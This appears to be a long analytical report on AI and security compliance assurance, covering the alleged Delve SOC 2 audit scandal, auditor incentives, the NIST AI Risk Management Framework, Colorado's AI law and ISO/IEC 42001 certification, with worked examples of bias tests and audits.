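The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve in 2024, had dropped the company from its directory. Kocalar confirmed the split, according to an Economic Times story that Infinity Compliance reposted. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* noted that Insight Partners, which had led the $32 million investment, appeared to have deleted posts about it, though it later restored the main one. Three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. However, investors and customers would have reason to leave to protect their own reputations, even if they thought the allegations were false.

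The litigation has not established anything yet either. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, describes a class action that connects Delve with a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the intruders attacked Mercor through LiteLLM, software that Mercor used. The first complaint on ComplianceHub.Wiki's list of suits over the breach was filed on 1 April and names only Mercor as a defendant.

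The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. If auditors have ignored professional standards, skipped peer review or worked without a licence, the AICPA says it will act against its members and can refer unlicensed firms to the state boards. These powers apply to accountants and do not clearly extend to a software company, which has no licence that could be revoked.

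The clearest professional response so far concerns SOC 2 work in general. In May 2026 the AICPA warned its peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short engagements, may now compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its finished engagements.

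The change from one file to five makes copied reports easier to catch because a reviewer can compare them. If a firm copied a third of its reports, a reviewer who drew five at random would get at least two copies 54% of the time. Reports like those DeepDelver describes would fail the AICPA's standard, but nobody has published a review of the firms that signed them.

The companies that passed on the reports may have the most to lose. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), hundreds of them may be relying on attestations that do not reflect real testing. Some handle American health records and could be prosecuted if they wrongly believe they comply with privacy law.

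### Why a careless audit sells

Suppose two accountants offer to examine the loan-model company. The first would take six weeks, charge $25,000, and probably find the login that stayed open. The second would take a week and charge $3,000, and has never recorded an exception. The bank will receive the report, but it neither chooses nor pays the accountant. If the bank checks only whether a SOC 2 report exists, the company gains nothing by hiring the first accountant and may have to explain an exception.

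In DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve, the price fell from $15,000 to $13,000, then to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor. For $6,000, Delve offered a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. If the testers had received all of the money, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. DeepDelver's post says Delve also reassured the customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. Delve's published replies do not discuss its prices.

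Buyers who receive these reports could stop this by reading them, and some do. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never opened the report, while others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company had no real ones to show and lost several deals. A careful buyer can do much of what the auditor should have done, but one customer's account does not show how many buyers are careful.

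Even a careful buyer is at a disadvantage, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and shared only with people who have a reason to see them. A single report written from a template reads as dull but reasonable. The repeated text becomes apparent only when someone compares several reports, which used to happen mainly at the audit firm and the vendor.

People in the trade had already noticed problems with SOC reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) came out a month before DeepDelver's post and did not mention Delve. In it, Terry O'Brien, who works for a large audit firm, says that any five reports from certain vendors are the same apart from the client's logo. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an AICPA alert about vendors whose websites listed auditors that did not seem to be licensed CPA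 firms. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven, but argues that Delve may have "industrialized" an existing problem.

O'Brien and Grant Thornton compete with the cheap firms, so they would like customers to believe that good work costs more. The vendors reply, with some justification, that their tools make SOC 2 affordable for small companies. Software that reads the login records directly can also check all 40 leavers, while an accountant working from screenshots checks ten. Collecting evidence faster should improve the audit, as long as somebody still looks at the evidence and is free to report problems.

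Cheap and undemanding audits also appeal most to companies with weak security, and the TRUSTe privacy seal that Edelman studied shows where this can lead. Unlike the seal, a SOC 2 report names the firm that signed it. If careful companies hire auditors known to be strict, the auditor's name can be informative even when having a SOC 2 report is not. But that helps only buyers who know the audit firms, and nobody seems to have compared companies' security by auditor.

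An auditor paid by its client can still do an honest audit. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and a large firm that signs a false opinion to please one client risks losing many others. That risk does less to deter a small firm that gets nearly all its work from a single vendor, and less still if the owners can close the firm and start again under a new name.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

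Economists have tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm they hired. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid for some of the plants over two years.

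The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new terms, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new terms, the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring properly. A separate team then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the repeat measurements. At the end, the researchers measured the pollution from plants in both groups.

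The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% were.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at plants they had been randomly assigned to than at plants that had hired them. The difference evidently came from their incentives rather than their ability to measure smoke.

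The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old terms. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop that size would make a median plant cleaner than about 58% of the others. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. This is better evidence than exists for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, because plants were randomly assigned to the stricter audits and the researchers measured the harm itself.

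The experiment cannot show which of the changes produced the effect, since the plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A reform that adopted only one of them might achieve much less. For example, without repeat measurements, an auditor who is assigned at random and paid from a pool has no reason to favor the plant, but also no reason to climb the chimney and measure its emissions.

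### Could the remedy work for SOC 2?

A second team could recheck part of a SOC 2 audit, much as the team in Gujarat rechecked the smoke readings, because some controls are matters of fact, such as whether a laptop is encrypted or a former employee's login is closed. Suppose an auditor reported clean results for every control, and one in ten was false. A team that repeated ten randomly chosen tests at one client would have a 65% chance of finding at least one false result. If it did the same at six of the auditor's clients, the chance would be over 99%. The checks at each client can therefore be sparse, as long as they cover several of the same auditor's clients.

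AICPA peer review is a weaker check than repeating the auditor's tests, because the reviewer looks at the auditor's files, and a folder of convincing screenshots can pass. Repeating a test means going back to the client's system, which costs more and has to happen before the logs expire.

Other parts of a SOC 2 report can't be checked against a physical measurement such as a smoke reading. An auditor must judge whether a company has considered the right risks and whether its controls are suitable for them. Two honest accountants may disagree, and a third opinion would not show which of them was right. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second team would tempt both teams to use safe standard phrases. Their reports could then agree perfectly, as the 259 leaked reports do, without showing that the judgments in them were right.

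Random assignment also has drawbacks that hardly arise with chimney inspections. A company may get an accountant who has never seen the kind of cloud system it uses. And a fixed fee suits a standard measurement better than an examination that could take three days at one company and three months at another.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can impose such a scheme. The law required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could punish them based on the audit's findings. SOC 2 is voluntary, so if one group of auditors accepted random assignment and repeat tests, companies could go to another group, as they did in Britain when the strict c:cure scheme had to compete with a cheaper certificate. A very large buyer could still require its suppliers to get the stricter audit. Some people have proposed a body to audit the auditors of AI, and a similar body could carry out the repeat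 tests.

A single audit of an AI system would involve both fact and judgement. A second team could run the same test applications through the loan model and check whether the gap in approval rates between groups was the same, provided the company had kept the exact version of the model. But the team could not measure whether the company was right to accept a gap of that size.

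## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: guidance that cannot be certified

The main American framework for AI risk also lets the company decide how large a gap is acceptable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. It contains only guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI, so no organisation can fail it and certification bodies have no requirements to certify against.

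### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation writes policies, assigns responsibilities and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it works out what each system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it has mapped, and under Manage, it ranks those risks and acts on them. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories within these functions.

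NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the framework's subcategories as outcomes rather than orders. At the loan company, managers following MAP 1.5 would decide how much risk they will tolerate and write it down. MEASURE 2.11 deals with bias, and under GOVERN 2.3 senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that users may select the subcategories that suit their resources.

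In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which is a version of the framework adapted to one technology or industry. The profile covers 12 risks, including false statements that a model presents as fact, leaks of personal data, and information that helps people make weapons. Another online summary, *NIST: Generative AI Profile*, puts the number of suggested actions at more than 200. The profile gives companies more detailed suggestions but sets no threshold for compliance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page presents the actions as options to fit an organisation's own "goals and priorities", so a company that adopts 20 of them has followed the profile as much as one that adopts them all.

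### Why NIST made it voluntary and flexible

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required NIST to develop a voluntary framework, as the software vendor Holistic AI explains in *NIST AI RMF Core*. NIST then consulted companies, researchers and the public through three workshops and two rounds of comments on drafts.

The framework's flexibility has more to do with the nature of AI risk. NIST wanted one document for every industry and every use of AI, and a limit on differences in loan approval rates between groups would not apply to a system that predicts when a pump will break. NIST also pointed out that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. The acceptable level of risk depends on the use and the law, and changes over time.

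NIST therefore "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. An auditor needs metrics and thresholds to decide that a company has failed. The loan company could still pay an assessor to compare its practices with all 72 subcategories, but the assessor would have to invent the pass marks, and another assessor might invent different ones. The British code of practice for information security had the same problem until BSI added a second part containing requirements, which NIST has not done for AI.

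NIST warned that using the framework would not by itself change an organisation's culture or incentives. It left later evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

### Turning MEASURE 2.11 into a test

In MEASURE 2.11, NIST calls on an organisation to evaluate the fairness and bias problems it found under Map and to record the results. The loan company could do this in an afternoon. An engineer measures the model's accuracy for men and women separately, gets 85% for both, and saves the figures in a spreadsheet.

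The company might not even need the spreadsheet if it never identified bias as a risk under Map, because it would then have nothing to evaluate. MEASURE 1.1 also allows an organisation to leave risks unmeasured, as long as it documents them.

To make the subcategory auditable, somebody has to settle six things: the population, the metric, the threshold, the sample, the evidence and the condition for failure. One version might read as follows:

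*Before each release, the company shall run the new version of the model on 4,000 men and 4,000 women, drawn at random from everyone who applied to its client banks in the previous 12 months. It shall calculate the share of each group that the model would approve. The gap between the two shares, plus its 95% margin of error, shall be less than five percentage points. The company shall keep the model version, the data and the results so that an auditor can repeat the test. The company fails if it releases a version that it has not tested or that did not meet the limit.*

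NIST leaves all six choices open, and a weak choice on any one of them can make the test nearly impossible to fail:

| Choice left open | In this test | A weak choice |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who applied in the past year | Existing borrowers, nearly all of whom the model would approve |
| Metric | Gap in approval rates | Overall accuracy for each group |
| Threshold | Five points, fixed in advance | A limit that the company sets after seeing the result |
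| Sample | 4,000 people per group, drawn at random | 50 people per group, with only a statistically significant gap counting as a failure |
| Evidence | Everything needed to repeat the test | A signed summary |
| Condition for failure | Releasing an untested version or one that missed the limit | Having no record that anyone discussed the result |

The weak metric is the easiest to miss because accuracy sounds like a sensible thing to measure. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, among men and women alike, and that the model makes these decisions:

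| Per 1,000 applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but the model refuses them | 50 | 120 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves them | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 150 | 150 |
| Approvals in total | 650 | 510 |

The model is right 85% of the time for both men and women, so the engineer's spreadsheet shows no bias. Yet 20% of women who would repay are refused, compared with 8% of men who would.

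Wrongful refusals would be a better metric than approvals, but the company usually cannot count them, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Approval rates are easier to audit because every decision leaves a record. New York City made a similar choice for hiring software when it adopted the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. But a gap in approvals can also come from a real difference in income, so a company with a careful model might fail.

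Sample size matters almost as much. This model's approval gap is 14 points, but with 50 men and 50 women, a test that counts only statistically significant gaps would miss it about 70% of the time. A company that wants to hide a gap would therefore prefer a small sample. Adding the margin of error to the measured gap gives the company a reason to use a larger one. A company that measures a gap of two points passes with 4,000 people per group, where the margin is about 2.2 points, but fails with 1,000, where it is about 4.3.

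Two competent auditors who repeated this test should reach the same verdict, but that does not make the test effective. The company could pass by refusing another 120 men in every 1,000, which would cut the gap to two points without helping any women. No statistical rule determines that the limit should be five points rather than three or ten. Someone with the authority to set the limit has to choose and defend it, and NIST left that to each organisation.

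### Whether a given system may be deployed

The framework does address whether an organisation should release a model, so it is slightly unfair to complain that a company can work through all of it without learning whether it may do so. After Map, an organisation should know enough to make a first "go/no-go decision". Under the first Manage subcategory, the organisation determines whether development or deployment should go ahead. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because it is already causing severe harm, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks.

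But the organisation decides what counts as unacceptable. MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark, since the organisation demonstrates that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within a tolerance it has set itself. If one loan company accepts a gap of 20 points and another only two, both could follow the framework faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same model.

NIST's defenders can reply that the agency writes voluntary guidance and has no power to license anything, and that a wrong national limit would be worse than none. A company that writes down its tolerance also gives others something to challenge. The bank could read the figure of 20 points, refuse it, and write a limit of five into the contract. NIST's crosswalks, which are tables matching the framework to other standards, may also help a company that later wants a certificate.

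This defence works best where someone other than the developer has already set a limit. NIST tells organisations to follow their industry's existing rules and, where there are none, to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance themselves. The developer of a new kind of system with no industry rules therefore has to judge its own product. NIST concedes that where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate, a risk-management framework may be "not yet readily applicable".

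### Security controls that assessors already check

NIST has since begun work on more specific guidance. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies apply to their computer systems and regularly assess. One control, AC-06 ("least privilege"), limits people and programs to the access they need for their work. An assessor can list everyone who can change a model and ask why each person needs that access.

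An overlay is a selection of controls from this catalogue, adapted to a particular use. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including chatbots, AI agents and the development of models. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", so NIST's project page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The existing drafts still use "AI".

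In its outline of the overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. The overlay would add what is specific to AI. For example, least privilege would limit the access of models and the software that feeds them data, as well as people.

Most of these additions look like guidance too. For each control, NIST can change the requirement, recommend a value for a blank that the organisation normally fills in (such as how often to scan for weaknesses), or add explanatory discussion. Of the 11 sample controls in the outline's summary table, NIST marks all for added discussion, one for a recommended value and none for a change to the requirement. An assessor could therefore fail an organisation for not meeting the underlying control, but would find it harder to fail one for not following the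 AI-specific advice. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so these proportions may change.

Organisations would apply the overlay's controls as needed, and elsewhere NIST invites them to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. A federal agency or a large customer could still require its suppliers to adopt some of these controls or suggestions.

The overlays also deal only with security. One of the outline's examples is a model that reads job applicants' CVs and predicts who will succeed. An assessor using the overlay could check whether an outsider can tamper with the model or steal the CVs, but could not use the proposed controls to find out whether the model marks women down.

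NIST planned to publish the first overlay for comment by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST selects the controls by matching them to its 2025 list of known attacks on AI systems. On 9 November 2026, it issued a draft of a new edition of that list, which focuses on attacks against AI agents (NIST, 2026).

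### The Cyber AI Profile and the revised framework

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, starting from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older set of voluntary guidelines. It covers three subjects: protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, it suggests what AI changes. More than 6,500 people contributed ideas, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The profile is useful for planning, but it is guidance built on other guidance and sets no pass mark.

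The profile is also at an early stage. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. ExecutiveGov, a federal contracting news site, reported that NIST planned to publish a fuller draft later in 2026. NIST held three working sessions in April and May, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight without becoming more precise. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) warns that NIST's draft profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for people suing over a breach. A company might then have to show that it followed guidance that doesn't clearly define what counts as failing to follow it.

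NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's website. The instruction is directly relevant to GOVERN 3, which concerns workforce diversity, but does not mention bias in AI systems. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of version 2.0, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework, for public comment. Version 1.0, from 2023, remains the finished edition until NIST adopts a final text.

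### Colorado's legal defence

Colorado tried to give the framework legal force. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan, to take "reasonable care" to protect them from discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies could demonstrate this care by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The Act also recognised ISO/IEC 42001. A company that found and fixed a violation itself could use its compliance with either document as part of a defence.

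Suppose Colorado's attorney general had sued a lender over the model with the 14-point gap. The lender could have cited MEASURE 2.11, produced its spreadsheet showing 85% accuracy for both men and women, and argued that it had evaluated bias and documented the results. An expert for the state could have cited the same guideline and replied that no competent person would use accuracy to look for this kind of bias.

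Vague wording causes fewer problems in court than in an audit, though. A judge can hear both experts and decide whether the lender's choice was reasonable, as courts do in negligence cases. An auditor with a few days and a list of criteria needs to know in advance what counts as reasonable, and so does a company that wants to know before release whether it will have a defence.

No court had to decide, because the Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company x.AI went to court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce the Act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. LawFuel reports that the replacement passed the state House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

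The new law drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments, the compulsory risk-management programme and the defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* welcomes the removal of "vague standards" and notes that the state now leaves discrimination by AI to its existing discrimination laws. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, still recommends following NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but says that doing so is no longer a statutory defence in Colorado.

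The repeal is weak evidence against using NIST's framework in law. Technology companies had complained about the cost of the whole Act, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that some would stop doing business in the state. The federal government was also pressing states not to regulate AI. None of these objections depended on how the Act treated NIST's framework.

The duties that replaced it are narrower and easier to check. From 1 January 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays the law, companies will have to tell people about automated decisions and keep records. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. An investigator can check whether a lender notified a woman it turned down. But the lender could send every notice on time and keep using the model with the 14-point gap,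 unless someone brought a case under the older discrimination laws.

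## ISO/IEC 42001: what an AI management certificate covers

A company that wants a certificate for how it manages AI risk usually turns to ISO/IEC 42001, because NIST's framework doesn't offer one. This management system standard dates from December 2023. Its main clauses are requirements, so an organisation can fail it. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply. Even a sole trader qualifies, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the industry group AIQI Consortium.

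### What the standard copies and what it adds

Much of the main text is not specific to AI. ISO/IEC (2023) explain in the introduction that the standard follows a "harmonized structure", with the same clause numbers, titles and core definitions as their standards for quality, security and privacy. For example, a chatbot company must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, because ISO includes this requirement in all its management standards.

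| Clause | What the organisation must do | What is specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide the scope and who has a stake in it | Consider what its AI systems are for, and whether it develops, supplies or uses them |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt a policy and assign responsibilities | Little beyond the subject of the policy |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks, choose controls and set objectives | Count harm to individuals and society, and assess the impact of AI systems |
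| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | Little |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Repeat the impact assessments too |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have top managers review the system | Little |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Nothing |

The risk process in clause 6, including the Statement of Applicability, closely follows ISO/IEC 27001, but the organisation must also consider how each risk could affect individuals and societies.

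The main addition is the impact assessment. An organisation has to assess how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the organisation, and then "consider" the results in its risk assessment. It could therefore find that a system will probably harm some people and still release it, provided the managers responsible accept the remaining risk. The organisation also decides who may see the impact assessment. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes separate guidance on such assessments that ISO published in May 2025, but following that guidance doesn't require a certificate.

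Risk assessments and impact assessments overlap in practice. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes how the company StackAware did both. Its risk assessment already covered political bias and infringement of other people's copyright, as well as the company's own losses. Its impact assessment then covered matters such as law and public policy, and examined the company's use of an OpenAI service to transcribe speech.

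### Thirty-eight controls without a pass mark

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), India's identical edition of the standard, gives them in full. Twenty-five of the controls require the organisation to document something. None of the 38 sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups.

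Two controls come closest to a product test. Under A.6.2.4, the organisation defines how it will verify and validate a system, and under A.6.2.5, it ensures that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". An auditor can fail an organisation that ignores its own requirements. But the organisation decides which requirements are appropriate, and it may leave out any control in the annex if it can justify the omission.

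Annex B offers advice on how to implement each control. ISO/IEC label this annex "normative", which normally means binding, but the advice uses "should", and organisations may change it or use their own methods. A company must consider the advice but does not have to explain why it rejected any of it.

### Auditing a company that sells a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Employers interview the people who score above 60. Twenty of the employees design, test or maintain the tool. A large customer has asked for a certificate, so the company prepares these documents:

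| Document | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Development and supply of the CV-screening tool |
| Risk criteria | Among applicants whom recruiters judge suitable, the shares of men and women scoring above 60 may differ by at most five percentage points |
| Risk assessment | The tool may give suitable women lower scores than suitable men; likelihood three out of five, damage four out of five |
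| Risk treatment plan | Test every release on 2,000 CVs that recruiters have already judged; the head of product stops any release that exceeds the limit |
| Impact assessment | A suitable applicant may lose a job without knowing why; employers may reject people automatically although the tool is only meant to advise |
| Statement of Applicability | 37 controls apply; the one on suppliers does not, because the company trains its own model |

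The number of people who work on AI determines the basic length of the audit. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, an audit firm's page that cites ISO/IEC 42006, gives seven auditor days for a company that handles the whole life cycle of its product with 16 to 25 people, and two auditors could share those days. At eight hours a day, that allows about 75 minutes of auditor time for each of the seven clauses and 38 controls, including report writing.

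Headcount is a poor guide to how much harm a tool can do, since ten people can build software that screens a million applicants. Certifiers therefore adjust the audit time they calculate from headcount. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, adds or subtracts a percentage for factors such as complex systems, regulated industries and sensitive uses. Hiring would probably count as a sensitive use and lengthen the audit.

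The auditor spends most of stage 1 reading. When LRQA is the certification body, the visit usually lasts two days, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The auditor notices that the tool uses another firm's software to extract text from CVs, so the company's reason for leaving out the control on suppliers does not hold. The company can correct this before stage 2, which typically follows four to 12 weeks later, according to Tamura.

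At stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules. The auditor picks four of the 12 versions the company released in the past year. For each, the auditor compares the date of the test report with the release log and checks that the head of product approved the result. The auditor also interviews the engineer who ran the tests, traces one batch of training CVs to its source, and reads the complaints from applicants.

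Three reports are in order. The tool passed in the fourth, but that report is dated two days after the release. This would normally be a minor nonconformity, which need not delay the certificate.

If none of the four versions had a test report, the nonconformity would be major, because the company's main protection against bias would be documented but not carried out. Having no impact assessment would also be a major nonconformity, as would releasing a version that missed the five-point limit without anyone accepting the risk. The auditor must describe the evidence for a nonconformity but may not suggest its cause or a solution. If the certifier cannot verify within six months of the end of stage 2 that the company has corrected a major nonconformity, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate.

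A gap of 4.9 points would not be a nonconformity. A gap of 14 points might not be one either, if the company had set its limit at 15 and its managers had approved the risk. An auditor has some grounds to object, because the audit must establish that the company has identified the controls it needs, but the auditor judges that need from the company's own risk assessment.

The auditor might never run the AI tool, because the rules for certifiers require only interviews, observation and a review of records. Other methods are optional. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

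### How the certified tool fails nurses

The company built its set of 2,000 test CVs from applications for software jobs. Then a hospital buys the tool to screen nurses.

Suppose the tool has a weakness that nobody has noticed. It gives scores above 60 to 85% of suitable applicants without a long career break, but to only 50% of those with one, whether they are men or women. Among the software engineers in the test set, 8% of women and 3% of men had taken a long break. The weakness therefore produced a gap of less than two points, and the tool passed easily. At the hospital, career breaks are more common, especially among women:

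| Suitable nurses | Number | Score above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Women without a long break | 520 | 442 |
| Women with a long break | 280 | 140 |
| Men without a long break | 180 | 153 |
| Men with a long break | 20 | 10 |

The tool puts 73% of suitable women and 82% of suitable men through to interview. It would break the company's own limit if anyone ran the test on nurses. Yet the company tested every release as it had promised, and its records are accurate.

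A good auditor might have noticed that the company had never considered nurses. The impact assessment must take account of the setting in which customers use the tool, and an auditor who asked for a list of customers would have seen the hospital and could have recorded a nonconformity. Another competent auditor might have accepted an assessment that covered "recruitment" in general, since the standard does not define how specific the setting has to be.

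The problem could also emerge later. Annex A includes a control that lets people report harm from a system, and certifiers review complaints at the yearly surveillance audits. But a nurse who gets no interview is unlikely to suspect that her career break lowered a score she never saw, so the hospital would have to notice the pattern and report it.

At its current pace, the company will also release about 36 versions of the tool during the certificate's three-year term. Each surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first audit. The AIQI Consortium concedes that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent after retraining.

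### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces both in its checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The auditor also needs 24 hours of training and experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years.

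Audit teams must also know the laws on AI and understand the client's industry. Each team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and machine learning. A year's experience with AI is probably enough to ask where the test CVs came from, but may not be enough to find an unexpected weakness in a model. The certifier can send a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert is not allowed to act as an auditor.

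The leader of an audit team should have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done so when the rules came out in July 2025, so for a transition period of up to two years, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001 are accepted instead. This is sensible, because a shortage of qualified auditors contributed to the failure of the British security scheme c:cure. But it also means that someone whose background is mainly in auditing security can lead an AI audit.

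The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those on experience. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It may not outsource the audit or imply that hiring a particular consultant would make certification faster or cheaper. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

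ISO (2025) promises that the rules will make certification consistent and credible. Nobody seems to have tested this by having two certifiers audit the same company and comparing their decisions.

### Who holds a certificate

There seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) reported growing demand from model developers, cloud providers, law firms and advertising technology companies, but gave no total. Sigman and Tamura both work for Schellman, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

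Sigman notes that Microsoft requires the certificate from certain suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Pressure from such a large buyer, which c:cure lacked, may spread the standard whether or not certificates are informative.

A count would also have to separate accredited certificates from the rest. Before the final draft of the standard was out, one organisation claimed to be the first to hold a certificate, according to Sigman. Every year, an accreditation body watches a certifier carry out an audit and reviews its methods and staff. The distinction is real, though Schellman gains from it because it is accredited.

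Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. ISO/IEC published its rules for certifiers of AI management systems six months later, so the first audit took place under the general rules for certifiers. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had a working process for assessing AI risks and deciding what to do about them. It does not show that Schellman tested a Claude model or agreed with Anthropic about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, and the standard does not require a new certification decision for each one.

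A certificate's scope matters as much for ISO/IEC 42001 as for ISO/IEC 27001. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate covering four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Customers could check whether the service they were buying was listed. To know which activities the auditors covered at Anthropic, a customer needs the exact wording of the certificate's scope. Certifiers must normally disclose a client's scope on request, so a customer can ask Schellman as well as Anthropic.

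### Process against product

The main criticism of the standard is that the certificate covers the company that made a tool, not the tool a hospital buys. The bodies that publish and sell the standard do not dispute this. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* presents the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The CV-screening company may advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not put the certifier's mark on the tool.

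The AIQI Consortium thinks a new organisation could be certified before it is fully operational, as long as it can show that its policies and procedures are in place. This fits poorly with ISO/IEC 42006, under which auditors determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives of its management system, because a company without customers can have achieved very few of them.

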